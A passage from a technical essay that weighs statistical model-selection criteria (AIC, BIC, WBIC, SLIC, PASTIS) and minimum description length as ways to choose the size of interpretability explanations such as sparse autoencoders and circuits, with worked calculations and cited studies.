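In the last row, the true model is among the candidates, but 500 values are too few to estimate ten parameters well, so a smaller model predicts better. AIC does better than BIC here, as it does when no candidate is true.

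No criterion can have all the advantages of both AIC and BIC. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) reports Yang's 2005 proof that, in regression, a consistent criterion cannot also be minimax-rate optimal. A criterion is minimax-rate optimal if its worst-case prediction error shrinks as fast as any method's could. AIC has this property for many regression problems.

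The theorem does allow a weaker combination. A criterion can be both consistent and asymptotically efficient if the data-generating process stays fixed as the sample grows, instead of being the worst case for each sample size. The Bridge criterion, which *Bridging AIC and BIC* (2015) introduced for autoregressive models, adds a smaller penalty for each further parameter than for the one before. With 500 observations, the penalty is 63 for the first parameter and 6.3 for the tenth. In the three simulations of Ding and colleagues, the criterion's efficiency was 0.93, 0.76 and 0.67, close to that of the better of AIC and BIC each time.

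### A network without noise

These results assume that the data are noisy, that the analyst cannot choose the sample size, that each of the k parameters affects the predictions, and that the model is regular, a condition explained below. BIC's consistency also requires a true model among the candidates. All of these premises are doubtful for explanations of a trained network.

If a thermometer gives a slightly different reading each time, a curve that passes through every reading fits the thermometer's errors as well as the temperature. A trained network has no errors of this kind, because the same input always gives the same activations, apart from rounding. A chatbot may pick its next word at random, but the network computes the same probabilities for that word every time. The residual of an SAE is therefore part of what the network computes. Consistent with this, Engels and colleagues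 found that the residual is partly predictable from the activation.

The absence of noise matters because both criteria measure misfit by −2 ln L, which equals n × ln(mean squared error) plus a constant if the errors are Gaussian with unknown variance. With noisy data, the error on new observations cannot fall below the variance of the noise, but for a network it can fall to zero, because the network's own weights reproduce its activations exactly. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which no finite penalty on parameters can offset, so the best explanation of a network by either criterion is the network itself.

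A researcher can exclude the exact copy from the candidates, since it explains nothing, and then ask whether AIC and BIC select one of reasonable size from the rest.

### The researcher chooses the sample size

An interpretability researcher can choose the sample size n by running a network on a million tokens or a billion, unlike a biologist who has measured 200 birds and has to work with n = 200. The choice has a large effect on which explanation scores best under AIC and BIC.

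The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. Take a model whose activations have 768 entries, such as GPT-2 small. One SAE feature has 768 encoder weights, 768 decoder weights and a bias, or 1,537 parameters. Assume that the SAE's errors are Gaussian and independent across entries and tokens. With n tokens there are 768n errors, so a new feature that cuts the squared error by a small fraction δ lowers −2 ln L by about 768nδ. BIC accepts the feature if

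768 n δ > 1,537 × ln n

With a billion tokens, the feature has to cut the squared error by about 4 parts in 100 million to improve the BIC. AIC has 2 in place of ln n, so its threshold is about 4 parts in a billion. With a million tokens, BIC's threshold is about 3 parts in 100,000, some 670 times higher than with a billion.

The same thresholds also determine how rare a feature can be and still be accepted. Suppose a feature halves the error on the tokens where it is active and changes nothing elsewhere. After a million tokens, BIC accepts the feature if it is active on at least one token in 18,000. After a billion tokens, one in 12 million is enough, even though the network and the feature are the same.

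These thresholds are also too low to limit the explanation's size. With a billion tokens, halving the squared error lowers −2 ln L by about 530 billion. BIC's penalty is 20.7 per parameter, so this reduction would offset the penalty for almost 26 billion additional parameters, roughly 200 times as many as GPT-2 small has. Minimising BIC would therefore allow an explanation far larger than the network, as long as each addition reduced the error a little.

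The independence assumption makes the thresholds too low. Errors on neighbouring tokens are probably correlated, so a billion tokens contain less information than a billion independent observations. If they contained only as much as ten million independent observations, BIC's threshold would rise to roughly 4 parts in a million. Running the network on more tokens would still lower it.

Dividing BIC by n gives ln(mean squared error) plus a penalty of (ln n)/n per parameter, where n now counts every independent error. This has the same form as misfit + λ × size, with λ equal to (ln n)/n. If the available data fix n, they also fix λ, but a researcher who can choose n can also choose λ. A convention could fix n, for example at the number of tokens that a model processes in a day of normal use, but someone would have to justify the convention.

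### What counts as a parameter

The number of parameters, k, is also hard to define. A circuit that keeps the network's original weights has no fitted parameters, whether it has 20 attention heads or 100, so k is zero and AIC and BIC rank such circuits only by fit. The criteria also don't penalise a missing interpretation, since an SAE feature adds 1,537 parameters to k whether or not researchers understand it.

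For an SAE, k also depends on what counts as part of the explanation. A dictionary with 16,000 features has about 25 million parameters. If 100 features are active on each token, their strengths over a billion tokens come to 100 billion numbers. The encoder computes these strengths from the activations, so they are not free parameters of the SAE. But the activations cannot be reconstructed from the dictionary alone, and counting the strengths as well would make k about 4,000 times larger.

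Even an agreed parameter count can mislead, because some parameters do not affect the predictions independently. The model y = a × b × x has two parameters, but the data can determine only their product, so a = 2 and b = 3 fit exactly as well as a = 1 and b = 6. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular if different parameter values always give different distributions and any small change in the parameters measurably changes the predictions, and singular otherwise. Models with layers or hidden variables are generally singular, and Watanabe concludes that neither AIC nor BIC can evaluate them.

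An SAE has a hidden layer, and some of the parameters in it can make no difference to the reconstruction. For example, if a feature's decoder direction is zero, its 768 encoder weights can take any values. An SAE is also overcomplete, meaning that it has more features than the activations have entries, and *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that many different dictionaries can then produce the same reconstructions.

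*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the ambiguity can remain even when the dictionary is fixed. In the earlier example with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the first two features reproduce the activation (3.1, 3.9) exactly. So do the first and third, at strengths 0.175 and 4.875. Both descriptions use two features and have no error, so we cannot choose between them by fit or by the number of active features.

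The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If the spark is larger than 2m, no activation has two different exact descriptions with at most m features each. The spark in the example is 3, so descriptions with one feature are unique, but those with two need not be. When activations have 768 entries, any 769 directions are dependent, so the condition can hold only for m up to 384. L0 is usually below this limit, but a few directions that nearly coincide with combinations of others can make the spark much smaller.

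### WAIC and WBIC

Watanabe's criteria replace the raw parameter count with something closer to an effective count. BIC's derivation assumes that the region of well-fitting parameters shrinks around a single point. In a singular model the best parameters can form a curve or a surface, so the region around them has a larger volume and the marginal likelihood is higher than BIC suggests. Watanabe showed that, to leading order,

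−2 ln(marginal likelihood) ≈ −2 ln L₀ + 2r ln n

Here L₀ is the likelihood at the best possible parameters, not the fitted ones. The number r is the real log canonical threshold, a quantity from algebraic geometry that describes how fast the volume shrinks. In a regular model, 2r equals k. In the model y = a × b × x, 2r is 1 although k is 2, which matches the intuition that only the product of a and b counts.

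Watanabe illustrated the difference using a linear network with six inputs, six outputs and H hidden units. The data came from a network with three hidden units.

| Hidden units H | Weights k | Effective count 2r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 11 |
| 2 | 24 | 20 |
| 3 | 36 | 27 |
| 4 | 48 | 30 |
| 5 | 60 | 32 |
| 6 | 72 | 34 |

The weights added after the third hidden unit are mostly redundant. Going from three units to six adds 36 weights but raises the effective count by only 7, so BIC would penalise the extra units about five times too heavily.

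In practice, nobody knows the true distribution, on which r depends. WBIC can be computed without knowing it, by averaging the misfit over many parameter values that fit reasonably well, with the usual weight of the data divided by ln n. Watanabe proved that this average has the same leading terms as the marginal likelihood. In 100 simulated data sets of 500 observations each, selecting the model by WBIC gave three hidden units every time.

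WAIC extends AIC as WBIC extends BIC, and estimates the loss on new data. Its penalty measures how much the predicted probability of each observation varies among parameter values that are plausible given the data. Parameters that don't affect the predictions therefore add nothing to the penalty. Watanabe's earlier paper, *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (2010), shows that in large samples WAIC gives the same estimate as holding out observations and predicting them.

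The correction can change which model is selected. In *Differentiable Causal Discovery for Singular Linear Models under Confounding* (2026), two causal diagrams fit almost equally well at a singular point. BIC gives the sparser diagram a better score, while WBIC scores the two almost equally. The difference in BIC scores comes from applying the full penalty to every parameter, not from the data.

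WBIC is hard to use on an SAE because it requires sampling from the distribution of plausible parameters. Watanabe's simulation took 250,000 steps for a model with at most 72 parameters, and a modest SAE has about 25 million. Statisticians could skip the sampling if they knew r, and simulations suggest that a criterion based on known values of r can be more accurate. But few values are known, according to *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019), which proposes a new way to estimate them.

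The other obstacle is that one of the conditions in Watanabe's proof can fail when a model is both singular and unable to reproduce the true distribution. SAEs are singular and always leave a residual, so the proof may not cover them.

Even an exact count of effective parameters would not solve the problem of sample size. If a feature's 1,537 parameters amounted to only 500 effective parameters, BIC's threshold would fall by a factor of three, whereas increasing the sample from a million tokens to a billion lowers it by a factor of 670.

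### No true model among the candidates

BIC's guarantee of finding the true model applies only if the true model is among the candidates. It may be for toy networks, because researchers sometimes build them to contain known mechanisms. For language models, every SAE that researchers have trained leaves a residual, even those with millions of features. Ding and colleagues explain that when no candidate is true, the best model typically grows with the sample, because more observations reveal weaker effects. There is then no fixed size for any criterion to find.

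A network may also have several equally good explanations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that when the inputs vary, circuit discovery methods recover structurally different circuits that implement the same computation. A consistent criterion would then have no single explanation to converge on, unless researchers first agreed to count these circuits as one.

An explanation of a network is meant to give insight, but neither criterion is well suited to that when no candidate model is true. In that case the theory favours AIC, which selects models for prediction. Ding and colleagues warn that a model selected this way may be only the lucky winner among close competitors, and that using it for insight "may be severely unreliable and misleading". BIC is suited to finding insight, but its guarantee holds only where a true model is available.

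Ding and colleagues describe an index that could show whether the candidates include a true model of moderate size. It compares the model sizes that AIC, BIC and the Bridge criterion select, and is near 1 if the candidates seem to include such a model and near 0 if not. In their simulations, it averaged 0.93 for the process with k = 3 and 0.13 for the process that was not autoregressive. Because it is calculated from these criteria, it would have the same problems with n and k if applied to SAEs.

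### Criteria for large libraries

Some recent criteria address problems that resemble those of interpretability. Physicists and biologists often want to find the equation behind a changing system by selecting a few terms from a large library of candidates, such as x, x² and x³. Chung, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering interpretable low-dimensional dynamics using maximum entropy*, argue that AIC and BIC are unsuitable for this when there are many data. The misfit term, n × ln(error), grows in proportion to n, while the penalties grow more slowly or not at all, so the criteria favour larger and larger models. Chung and colleagues want the selected model to be independent of the amount of data, and they propose

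SLIC = n ln(error) + n ln k = n ln(error × k)

Both terms now grow at the same rate, so the sample size no longer affects the ranking. The best model is the one with the smallest product of mean squared error and size.

Their criticism of BIC is too general. If the true equation is in the library, a superfluous term reduces n × ln(error) only by a chance amount that doesn't grow with n, and BIC's penalty eventually exceeds it. The criticism holds when every additional term brings a small real improvement, as is usual with explanations of networks.

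Under SLIC, the reduction in error needed to justify another feature would not depend on the number of tokens in the run. Adding one feature to an SAE with 16,000 features increases its size by one part in 16,000, so the new feature must cut the error by the same proportion, about 6 parts in 100,000. BIC's threshold after a billion tokens was about 1,500 times lower.

The weak point is the form of the penalty. Chung and colleagues first require the penalty to grow in proportion to n, which would also allow n ln(k²) or n ln(√k). They arrive at n ln k by assuming that swapping error and size should leave the score unchanged. But this result depends on measuring error as the mean squared error. If one applies the same assumption to the root mean squared error, the best model is the one with the smallest value of mean squared error × k².

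This can change which explanation ranks first. The three explanations compared earlier, A, B and C, had 10, 20 and 30 parts and left 40%, 30% and 5% unexplained. If these percentages are mean squared errors, error × k gives 4, 6 and 1.5, so C has the lowest, and so best, score. Error × k² gives 40, 120 and 45, so A ranks first. SLIC removes the need to choose n, but the result still depends on a choice that the derivation does not justify.

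A further difficulty arises if an SAE's error is proportional to k^(−a), where k is its size. The product of error and size is then proportional to k^(1−a), so SLIC always selects the smallest SAE available if a is below 1 and the largest if a is above 1.

Chung and colleagues tested SLIC on simulated systems and found that it recovered the correct equations across a range of noise levels and data lengths. They also used it as part of a larger method, which they applied to small recurrent neural networks with known structure. These are good tests of whether a criterion can find a short equation when one exists, but they provide little evidence about language models, which may have no short exact description.

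Another new criterion deals with the size of the library itself. Among a million useless candidates, the best one will look useful by luck, and the more candidates a researcher searches, the more impressive the luckiest will be. Gerardos (2025), in *Model selection for stochastic dynamics*, derives a penalty from the statistics of such extreme values. The criterion is called PASTIS, and its penalty is

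k × ln(n₀ / p)

where n₀ is the number of candidates in the library and p is the accepted probability of selecting more parameters than necessary. With p = 0.05, the penalty per parameter is 12.2 for a library of 10,000 candidates and 20.2 for one of 30 million, the number of features in the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gerardos reports that PASTIS identified the exact model more often than AIC, BIC and cross-validation in several simulated systems, including the Lorenz equations, a standard example of chaos.

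PASTIS seems better suited to circuits than AIC and BIC, because building a circuit mainly means selecting parts from a large stock. Its p also has a clear meaning, although someone still has to choose it. But the penalty does not grow with the sample, so with enough data even a tiny real effect will exceed it. PASTIS can keep out parts that only seem to matter by chance, but researchers need another criterion to decide which real contributions are too small to include.

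### Overfitting to a finite set of inputs

Statistical penalties are still useful without noise, because researchers fit explanations to a finite number of inputs and interventions. An explanation can overfit to the particular inputs chosen, just as a curve can overfit to measurement errors. In an extreme case, a feature with 1,537 parameters fitted to the 768 activations on a single token could reproduce those activations exactly and be useless on every other token.

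Research on circuits provides evidence of this problem. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeatedly drew new samples from their sets of prompts and searched for the circuit again each time. On average, two of these circuits shared only 56% of the connections that appeared in either of them. The circuits also disagreed with the full model's answer 44% of the time. Some of this instability may come from the approximations that make the search feasible, but the choice of prompts clearly affects which circuit a researcher finds.

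When new inputs are easy to get, a researcher doesn't need a formula to estimate how well an explanation will do on them, because they can run the network on fresh text and measure the error directly. Ding and colleagues note that leaving out one observation at a time and predicting it from the others is, under certain conditions, equivalent to AIC in large samples. AIC's correction of 2k is useful mainly where such tests are hard to run or where every observation is needed for fitting. Neither is usually the case for an SAE trained on ordinary text.

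Interventions require more computation. According to Méloux and colleagues, measuring the exact causal effect of every connection takes two runs of the network for each connection on each input. A graph with 30,000 connections and 1,000 prompts would require 60 million runs. Some behaviours are also rare, and a researcher may have only a few dozen examples of a failure. In these cases n is small for reasons outside the researcher's control, as it is for the biologist with 200 birds, and the researcher still has to correct for chance.

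## Minimum description length: paying in bits for what is not explained

AIC and BIC each need an argument for how much one more parameter must improve the fit. The minimum description length principle (MDL) avoids this by measuring fit and size in the same unit, bits. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) traces MDL to a 1978 paper by the statistician Jorma Rissanen. Under MDL, the best explanation of some data is the shortest description of that data. The description must be exact, so it includes the model and a correction for whatever the model gets wrong, and its length counts the bits for both.

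MDL does not assume that the data contain noise or that any candidate model is true. In Rissanen's view, "noise" is just the bits that remain after a given model has shortened the description as far as it can. MDL therefore seems better suited than AIC or BIC to a trained network, which has no noise and probably no small true model.

### The two-part code

Imagine a sender who has recorded 1,000 yes/no answers from a network, and a receiver who has the inputs but not the answers. The sender transmits a model H, followed by whatever else the receiver needs to recover the answers D exactly. The message has the length

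L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the number of bits that state the model and L(D | H) is the number that state the data once the receiver has the model. Two-part MDL selects the H with the smallest total.

The sender and receiver have to agree on the code before they see the data. Otherwise they could let the single digit 1 stand for the answers that actually occurred, as Grünwald points out in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*.

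A code length corresponds to a probability. If codewords follow one another without commas, no codeword may be the beginning of another, as with 0, 10 and 11. Half of all long strings of binary digits begin with 0, a quarter with 10 and a quarter with 11. A codeword of length L begins a fraction 2^(−L) of all long strings, and the fractions cannot add up to more than 1, so they behave like probabilities. Conversely, any probability distribution has a code in which an outcome with probability P takes −log₂ P bits, apart from rounding. This gives L(D | H) = −log₂ P(D | H), which is the misfit term of AIC and BIC in different units.

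Most data cannot be compressed, because there are few short codewords. Grünwald shows that, under any fixed code, at most one string in 2^k can be shortened by more than k bits. If the 1,000 answers came from tossing a fair coin, the chance of shortening them by more than 20 bits would be below one in a million. A large reduction in length is therefore strong evidence of a pattern.

### A rule and its exceptions

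Sending the 1,000 answers without a rule takes 1,000 bits. Suppose a rule that takes 30 bits to state gets 980 of them right. Instead of sending every answer, the sender can transmit the rule and the positions of the 20 exceptions. One position among 1,000 takes about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000 is 9.97), so the exceptions take about 200 bits and the whole message about 230.

Suppose a second rule takes 60 bits to state. If it covers 8 of the exceptions, it saves 80 bits and the total falls to 210. If it covers only 5, it saves 50 bits and the total rises to 240, so the sender should leave it out. The description leaves 12 exceptions unexplained in the first case and 20 in the second, and nobody chose either number in advance. In the expression misfit + λ × size, the penalty λ is 1 because a bit used for rules and a bit used for exceptions lengthen the message equally.

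Ramírez and Sapiro (2010) used the same reasoning in *Sparse Coding and Dictionary Learning Based on the MDL Principle* to choose the size of a dictionary for describing images. They added up the bits for the dictionary, the strengths of its active entries and the remaining errors, then pruned entries that increased the total. On a collection of photographs, 250 entries survived, and the description took 4.08 bits per pixel. When they fitted the dictionary with a different measure of error, 245 survived.

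The number of bits needed for the exceptions depends on how the sender lists them. Sending 20 positions separately also encodes their order, which is irrelevant. There are 20! possible orders, so this wastes log₂ 20!, or about 61 bits. An enumerative code, which Ramírez and Sapiro use to record which dictionary entries are active, avoids this waste. The sender states how many exceptions there are, then identifies the right set among all sets of that size. For 20 exceptions among 1,000 positions, the count takes about 10 bits and the set takes 138.

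| Description | Total at 10 bits per exception | Total with the enumerative code |
|---|---|---|
| First rule, 20 exceptions | 230 | 178 |
| Both rules, 12 exceptions | 210 | 191 |

The better code reverses the decision because it encodes exceptions in fewer bits. A 60-bit rule now has to cover 10 exceptions to be worth adding, where 7 were enough before. The calculation therefore determines how many exceptions to leave unexplained only after someone has chosen a coding language. One reason to prefer the enumerative code here is that it gives the shorter message in both rows.

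Whether a rule shortens the total description also depends on the number of inputs. The rule that covered 5 exceptions in 1,000 inputs saved fewer than the 60 bits needed to state it. If it covers 50 in 10,000, it saves about 660 bits, far more than it takes to state. Some tasks have a fixed number of possible inputs. For example, there are exactly 10,000 ways to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and a researcher can describe the network's answers to all of them. Open-ended text has no such limit, so a researcher who can choose the sample size can again influence which explanation gives the shortest total description.

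### Normalised maximum likelihood

The two-part code settles how to encode data once a model is given, but it leaves open how to encode the model. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another, which puts the method "in danger of becoming arbitrary". Refined MDL, which Rissanen completed in 1996, deals with this by giving a whole family of distributions one code. No individual member of the family then needs a codeword. The code comes from the normalised maximum likelihood (NML) distribution:

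P_NML(D) = P(D | θ̂(D)) / Σ P(D′ | θ̂(D′))

Here θ̂(D) stands for the parameter values that fit D best, and the sum runs over every data set D′ that could have occurred.

Suppose we toss a coin with unknown bias twice. If we choose the bias that best fits each result after seeing it, two heads has a probability of 1, two tails has a probability of 1, and each of the two mixed results has a probability of 1/4. These add up to 2.5, so we divide by 2.5 to get a probability distribution of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Encoding any result then takes log₂ 2.5, or about 1.3, more bits than if the sender and receiver had known the best-fitting bias in advance. This excess is the regret. *Theory as data compression* (2026) explains that NML minimizes the largest possible regret.

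The length of the data under NML is

−log₂ P(D | θ̂(D)) + COMP

where COMP, the complexity of the family, is the logarithm of the sum. It is large if the family can fit many different data sets well, so it measures flexibility directly instead of counting parameters. Grünwald illustrates the difference with two laws from psychophysics that relate the physical strength of a stimulus to how strong it feels. Stevens' law and Fechner's law both have two parameters. Yet when researchers generated small samples from Fechner's law, Stevens' law fitted them better 67% of the time. Counting parameters would miss this advantage, but COMP includes it.

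We can also use NML to check the code length for the exceptions. If we treat them as flips of a biased coin, the best-fitting rate of 2% gives a length of about 141 bits, and COMP adds about 5, for a total of about 147, compared with 148 for the enumerative code. *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions* (Boullé, Clérot and Hue, 2016) compares the two codes in general and suggests using the enumerative one in practice.

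### BIC as a large-sample approximation

For a well-behaved family with k parameters, and with many observations,

COMP ≈ (k/2) log₂(n/2π) + log₂ ∫ √|I(θ)| dθ

The Fisher information I(θ) measures how sharply the data distinguish neighbouring parameter values. Only the first term grows with n. If we keep just the growing part, the total length becomes −log₂ L + (k/2) log₂ n, where L is again the maximised likelihood. Multiplying by 2 ln 2 gives −2 ln L + k ln n, which is BIC.

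The penalty of ½ log₂ n is the number of bits needed to state a parameter to within about 1/√n, the precision that n observations allow. For a million observations, this is about 10 bits per parameter.

Grünwald objects to the common claim that MDL and BIC are the same. The BIC approximation drops the integral, which can decide the comparison in small samples, and it holds only if k stays fixed while n grows. When k is close to n, each further parameter adds much less than ½ log₂ n to COMP. The standard derivation also requires regular families, so it does not cover mixture models or SAEs.

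Calculating NML exactly is difficult because the sum covers every possible data set. For some very simple families, including the normal distributions with an unrestricted mean, the sum is infinite. Grünwald and Roos describe a remedy, the luckiness function, which gives some parameter values shorter codes and others longer ones. The sum can then be finite, but the researcher has to choose the function.

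Explanations in words raise a further difficulty. "This head copies names" is a single hypothesis with no parameters to adjust. A family with only one member has a COMP of zero, so refined MDL would add no bits for the statement's complexity, however long it was. Grünwald points out that comparing an unlimited list of such hypotheses by NML alone leads to severe overfitting, and he adds back a code for naming the hypothesis. The problem of choosing L(H) therefore returns for rules and labels.

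MDL also loses some of its guarantees when every candidate model is wrong. Grünwald describes classification problems in which MDL keeps selecting too complex a model no matter how much data there is. These problems have the same form as a rule with exceptions.

### Kolmogorov's structure function

In 1974 the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a way to look at the whole trade-off at once. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, develop the idea in detail. A model is now any finite set S of strings that includes the data x. Its size, K(S), is the length of the shortest computer program that lists the set. A receiver who has the list can find x from its position, which takes log₂ |S| bits, where |S| is the number of strings in the set. The structure function gives the best fit available at each size α:

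h(α) = the smallest log₂ |S| among sets that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α

The earlier example provides some points to compare, if we treat the stated costs of the rules as program lengths and add 10 bits for stating the number of exceptions:

| Set of strings | Bits for the set | Bits to find the data in it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 1,000 answers | about 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Strings that break the first rule 20 times | 40 | 138 | 178 |
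| Strings that break the combined rules 12 times | 100 | 91 | 191 |
| The actual answers alone | 178 | 0 | 178 |

No total can be lower than the length of the shortest program that prints the data, apart from a small constant. Suppose this minimum is 178 bits. Two sets in the table reach it, but 138 of the 178 bits in the last row only list exceptions. The set with the shorter description, at 40 bits, is the minimal sufficient statistic, meaning the simplest set that reaches the minimum. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) describes it as dividing the information in the data into structure, which is given by the set, and remaining randomness, which is given by the position within the set.

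The minimal sufficient statistic marks where to stop enlarging the model. A smaller model misses some structure. Beyond that size, each bit added to the model shortens the rest of the description by only one bit, and the model records noise. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that, among models of a given size, the sets on Kolmogorov's curve also fit the data best, meaning that the data look as typical of the set as possible. The result holds up to small terms logarithmic in the data's length. It applies to an individual string, whether or not a random process produced it, so in principle it covers a network's outputs.

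No one can calculate the curve. Imagine a program that could find the length of the shortest description of any string. With a few more lines, it could search for a string that has no description shorter than a million bits and print it. But the extended program would itself be a description of that string, and it would be far shorter than a million bits, so the original program cannot exist. A researcher can keep finding shorter descriptions, but has no general way to tell when one is the shortest. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that the quality of the fit is even harder to determine, because no procedure can approach it steadily from above or below.

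The researcher also cannot extrapolate from the known part of the curve, because Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that it can have almost any shape that never rises. It may be flat for a long stretch and then fall steeply when the model grows by a few bits. A researcher who has failed ten times to find a useful second rule therefore cannot conclude that the remaining exceptions are noise. Some strings also have no short summary of their structure. In *Algorithmic Statistics*, Gács, Tromp and Vitányi study rare objects whose minimal sufficient statistic is at least as complex as the object itself. If a network's behaviour were like this, an explanation that captured all its structure would be no shorter than a full record of the behaviour.

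### The cost of correcting an explanation

Gauderis and colleagues apply the two-part code to networks. The function that the network computes takes the place of the data, and the explanation takes the place of the model:

L(network) = L(explanation) + L(network | explanation)

The last term is the number of bits needed to correct the explanation until it matches the network. An SAE's residual, a pruned head, or a label that makes false predictions would each add bits.

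Gauderis and colleagues separate the two terms and set a tolerance for the error, although the formula seems to imply minimising their sum, as in the example with the rules. They do this because the network is known exactly, so there is no noise for the sum to filter out. They treat explanation as lossy compression, in which an engineer decides how much distortion to accept and then looks for the smallest file.

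Exact knowledge allows this separation but does not require it. Kolmogorov's structure function also applies to a string that is known exactly, and the two-part total still has a minimum. A stronger reason to separate the terms is that minimising their sum may select the wrong explanation. GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, which take roughly 2 billion bits to write out at 16 bits each. An explanation that takes a million bits to write and shortens the rest of the description by two million would lower the total, yet leave almost 2 billion bits unexplained. A 10,000-bit account of a safety-relevant behaviour might shorten the rest by only 5,000 bits, which would raise the total, although a researcher may need that account more.

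By separating the terms, however, Gauderis and colleagues give up the most attractive property of the two-part code, because the user must again choose how many exceptions to allow. A researcher who tolerates 20 errors keeps only the first rule, while one who tolerates 12 keeps both.

The user also chooses how to measure errors and on which inputs. Errors on ordinary text show whether the explanation matches what the network normally does, while errors under interventions also test its causal claims. Gauderis and colleagues apply the tolerance to each explained part, not just to the final output. A reader should be able to reconstruct what a part does from its description, so "a mathematical function" fails even though it is true of any part. If every part is exactly right, the whole is too, but with a tolerance above zero, small errors can accumulate across parts, as they did across the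 layers of the replacement models that Ameisen and colleagues tested.

### Structural cost and the cost to the reader

A reader who already knows the concepts may need a shorter explanation than one who doesn't. Gauderis and colleagues therefore split the length of an explanation into two terms. The structural term is the number of bits needed to write down the parts and their connections, and is the same for every reader. The reader-dependent term is the number of bits needed to relate those parts to concepts the reader has. Together they give an upper bound on the length of the shortest explanation, so lowering them does not necessarily lower that length.

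They calculate how many bits are needed to describe the structure of a small classifier that takes 64 input features and identifies one of two animals and one of two colours. In their diagrams, boxes are operations and wires carry information between them. Each box or wire takes 16 bits, and each parameter takes 8.

| Decomposition | Boxes and wires | Parameters | Structural cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
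| One undivided operation | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Separate outputs that share an intermediate step | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| Colour no longer uses the shared step | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The last decomposition is the shortest and the only one that separates the animal and colour computations. Gauderis and colleagues say that the constants matter less than the direction of the change. This is true of the final step, which saves bits whatever the constants are because it removes both a wire and eight parameters. But the comparison with the undivided operation depends on the constants. At 80 bits per box or wire, the undivided operation would take 2,288 bits to describe and the separated version 2,320.

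Their parsimony criterion states when such a change makes the explanation shorter overall:

saving in structural cost ≥ increase in reader-dependent cost

The final step in the table saves 80 bits, so it meets the criterion unless the new parts need more than 80 extra bits to interpret. The inequality follows from adding the two bit counts, but there is no established way to measure the extra bits needed for interpretation. In the example, Gauderis and colleagues simply judge that separating the colours makes nothing harder to interpret.

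For larger networks they suggest choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures people are likely to understand, such as sparse or low-dimensional ones. If the code ranked all decompositions in the same order as a reader would, every reduction in the length of the structural description would satisfy the criterion. This hope rests on a conjecture from Ayonrinde and Jaburi that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system. Only experiments with readers could show whether a particular code gives the right ranking.

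The formula for description length makes an explanation shorter if it leaves a part unlabelled. An unlabelled part adds its parameters to the structural term, just as a labelled part does, but adds nothing to the reader-dependent term. To avoid rewarding this, Gauderis and colleagues make completeness a separate requirement and look for the shortest explanation among those that give every part a meaning. They acknowledge that interpretations are usually partial in practice, so a researcher who compares two partial explanations by length should also report how many bits of each are in unlabelled parts.

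### A memorised table and a hidden rule

A network might memorise a yes or no for each of 1,000 names, with no pattern in the answers. The shortest description of the answers is then the table itself, at about 1,000 bits, because any rule would take at least as many bits to state as it saved. In terms of the structure function, nearly all of this is noise, but only in the sense that the entries have no shorter description. Every entry still affects what the network does. A researcher who reports that the network looks up the answer and attaches the table has explained the outputs completely, and it would be a mistake to demand a shorter explanation.

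The internal mechanism may take more bits to describe than the table. If the network spreads the table over 10,000 weights of 16 bits each, writing out those weights takes 160,000 bits, although they store only 1,000 bits of answers. Unless the researcher explains how the weights store the table, the explanation covers only the network's outputs and not its computation.

Suppose a network has ten on/off inputs and answers yes when an odd number of them are on. Half of the 1,024 possible combinations get a yes. Any rule that uses nine or fewer of the inputs gets exactly half the answers right, no better than guessing. A researcher who tries only such rules will still need 1,024 bits to describe what looks like another memorised table. The correct rule has no exceptions and might take 30 bits, so the description length would stay at 1,024 bits until the researcher tried that rule, then drop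 to 30.

Grünwald illustrates the same point with the digits of π, which look random although a short program generates them. He concludes that no one can ever rule out a better model that makes apparently noisy data very compressible. If a code fixed in advance saves 770 of 1,000 bits, chance is not a credible explanation, but if it saves nothing, the cause may be a memorised table or a rule that nobody has tried. Gauderis and colleagues suggest that if no successful compression exists, the parts have no simpler interpretation under the chosen code, though a failed search does not establish that no such compression exists.

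Looking inside the network can help distinguish the two cases. Finding a small group of weights that affects the answer for only one name when changed suggests a stored entry, while finding a circuit that combines all ten inputs step by step suggests a rule. The length of the outputs' description provides neither kind of evidence, so a researcher who reports 1,000 unexplained bits should also list the rules and internal tests that failed to reduce that number.

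A very short description may be of little use to a person. A short program can compute π, but a reader cannot predict the millionth digit without running it. Gauderis and colleagues note that standard measures of description length assume unlimited computing power, which makes them a poor model of human readers. They mention a possible replacement, epiplexity, which measures how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract.

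## How the number of features in a sparse autoencoder is chosen

Most researchers choose the size of a sparse autoencoder by training several of different sizes and comparing them on a few measures, not by using AIC, BIC or description length. They have to set two numbers, the dictionary size and L0.

*Med-SegLens* (2026), a study of networks that segment medical images, compared dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as long as the activation vector. The smallest gave broad features that were hard to interpret. In the largest, many features were dead, meaning they never activated. The researchers chose 16. Other researchers start from a convention. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) used a dictionary four times as long as the activation vector and the λ that brought L0 closest to 50. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as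 Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used the "canonical" SAEs from Google's first Gemma Scope release, where "canonical" means only that L0 is close to 100.

Dead features waste computation, and large dictionaries tend to have many of them. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. They found that up to 90% of features were dead without countermeasures. After two changes to the training procedure, only 7% were dead in their SAE with 16 million features. A low share of dead features shows that the SAE uses its dictionary, but the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that further tests are needed to show that the features correspond to anything in the model.

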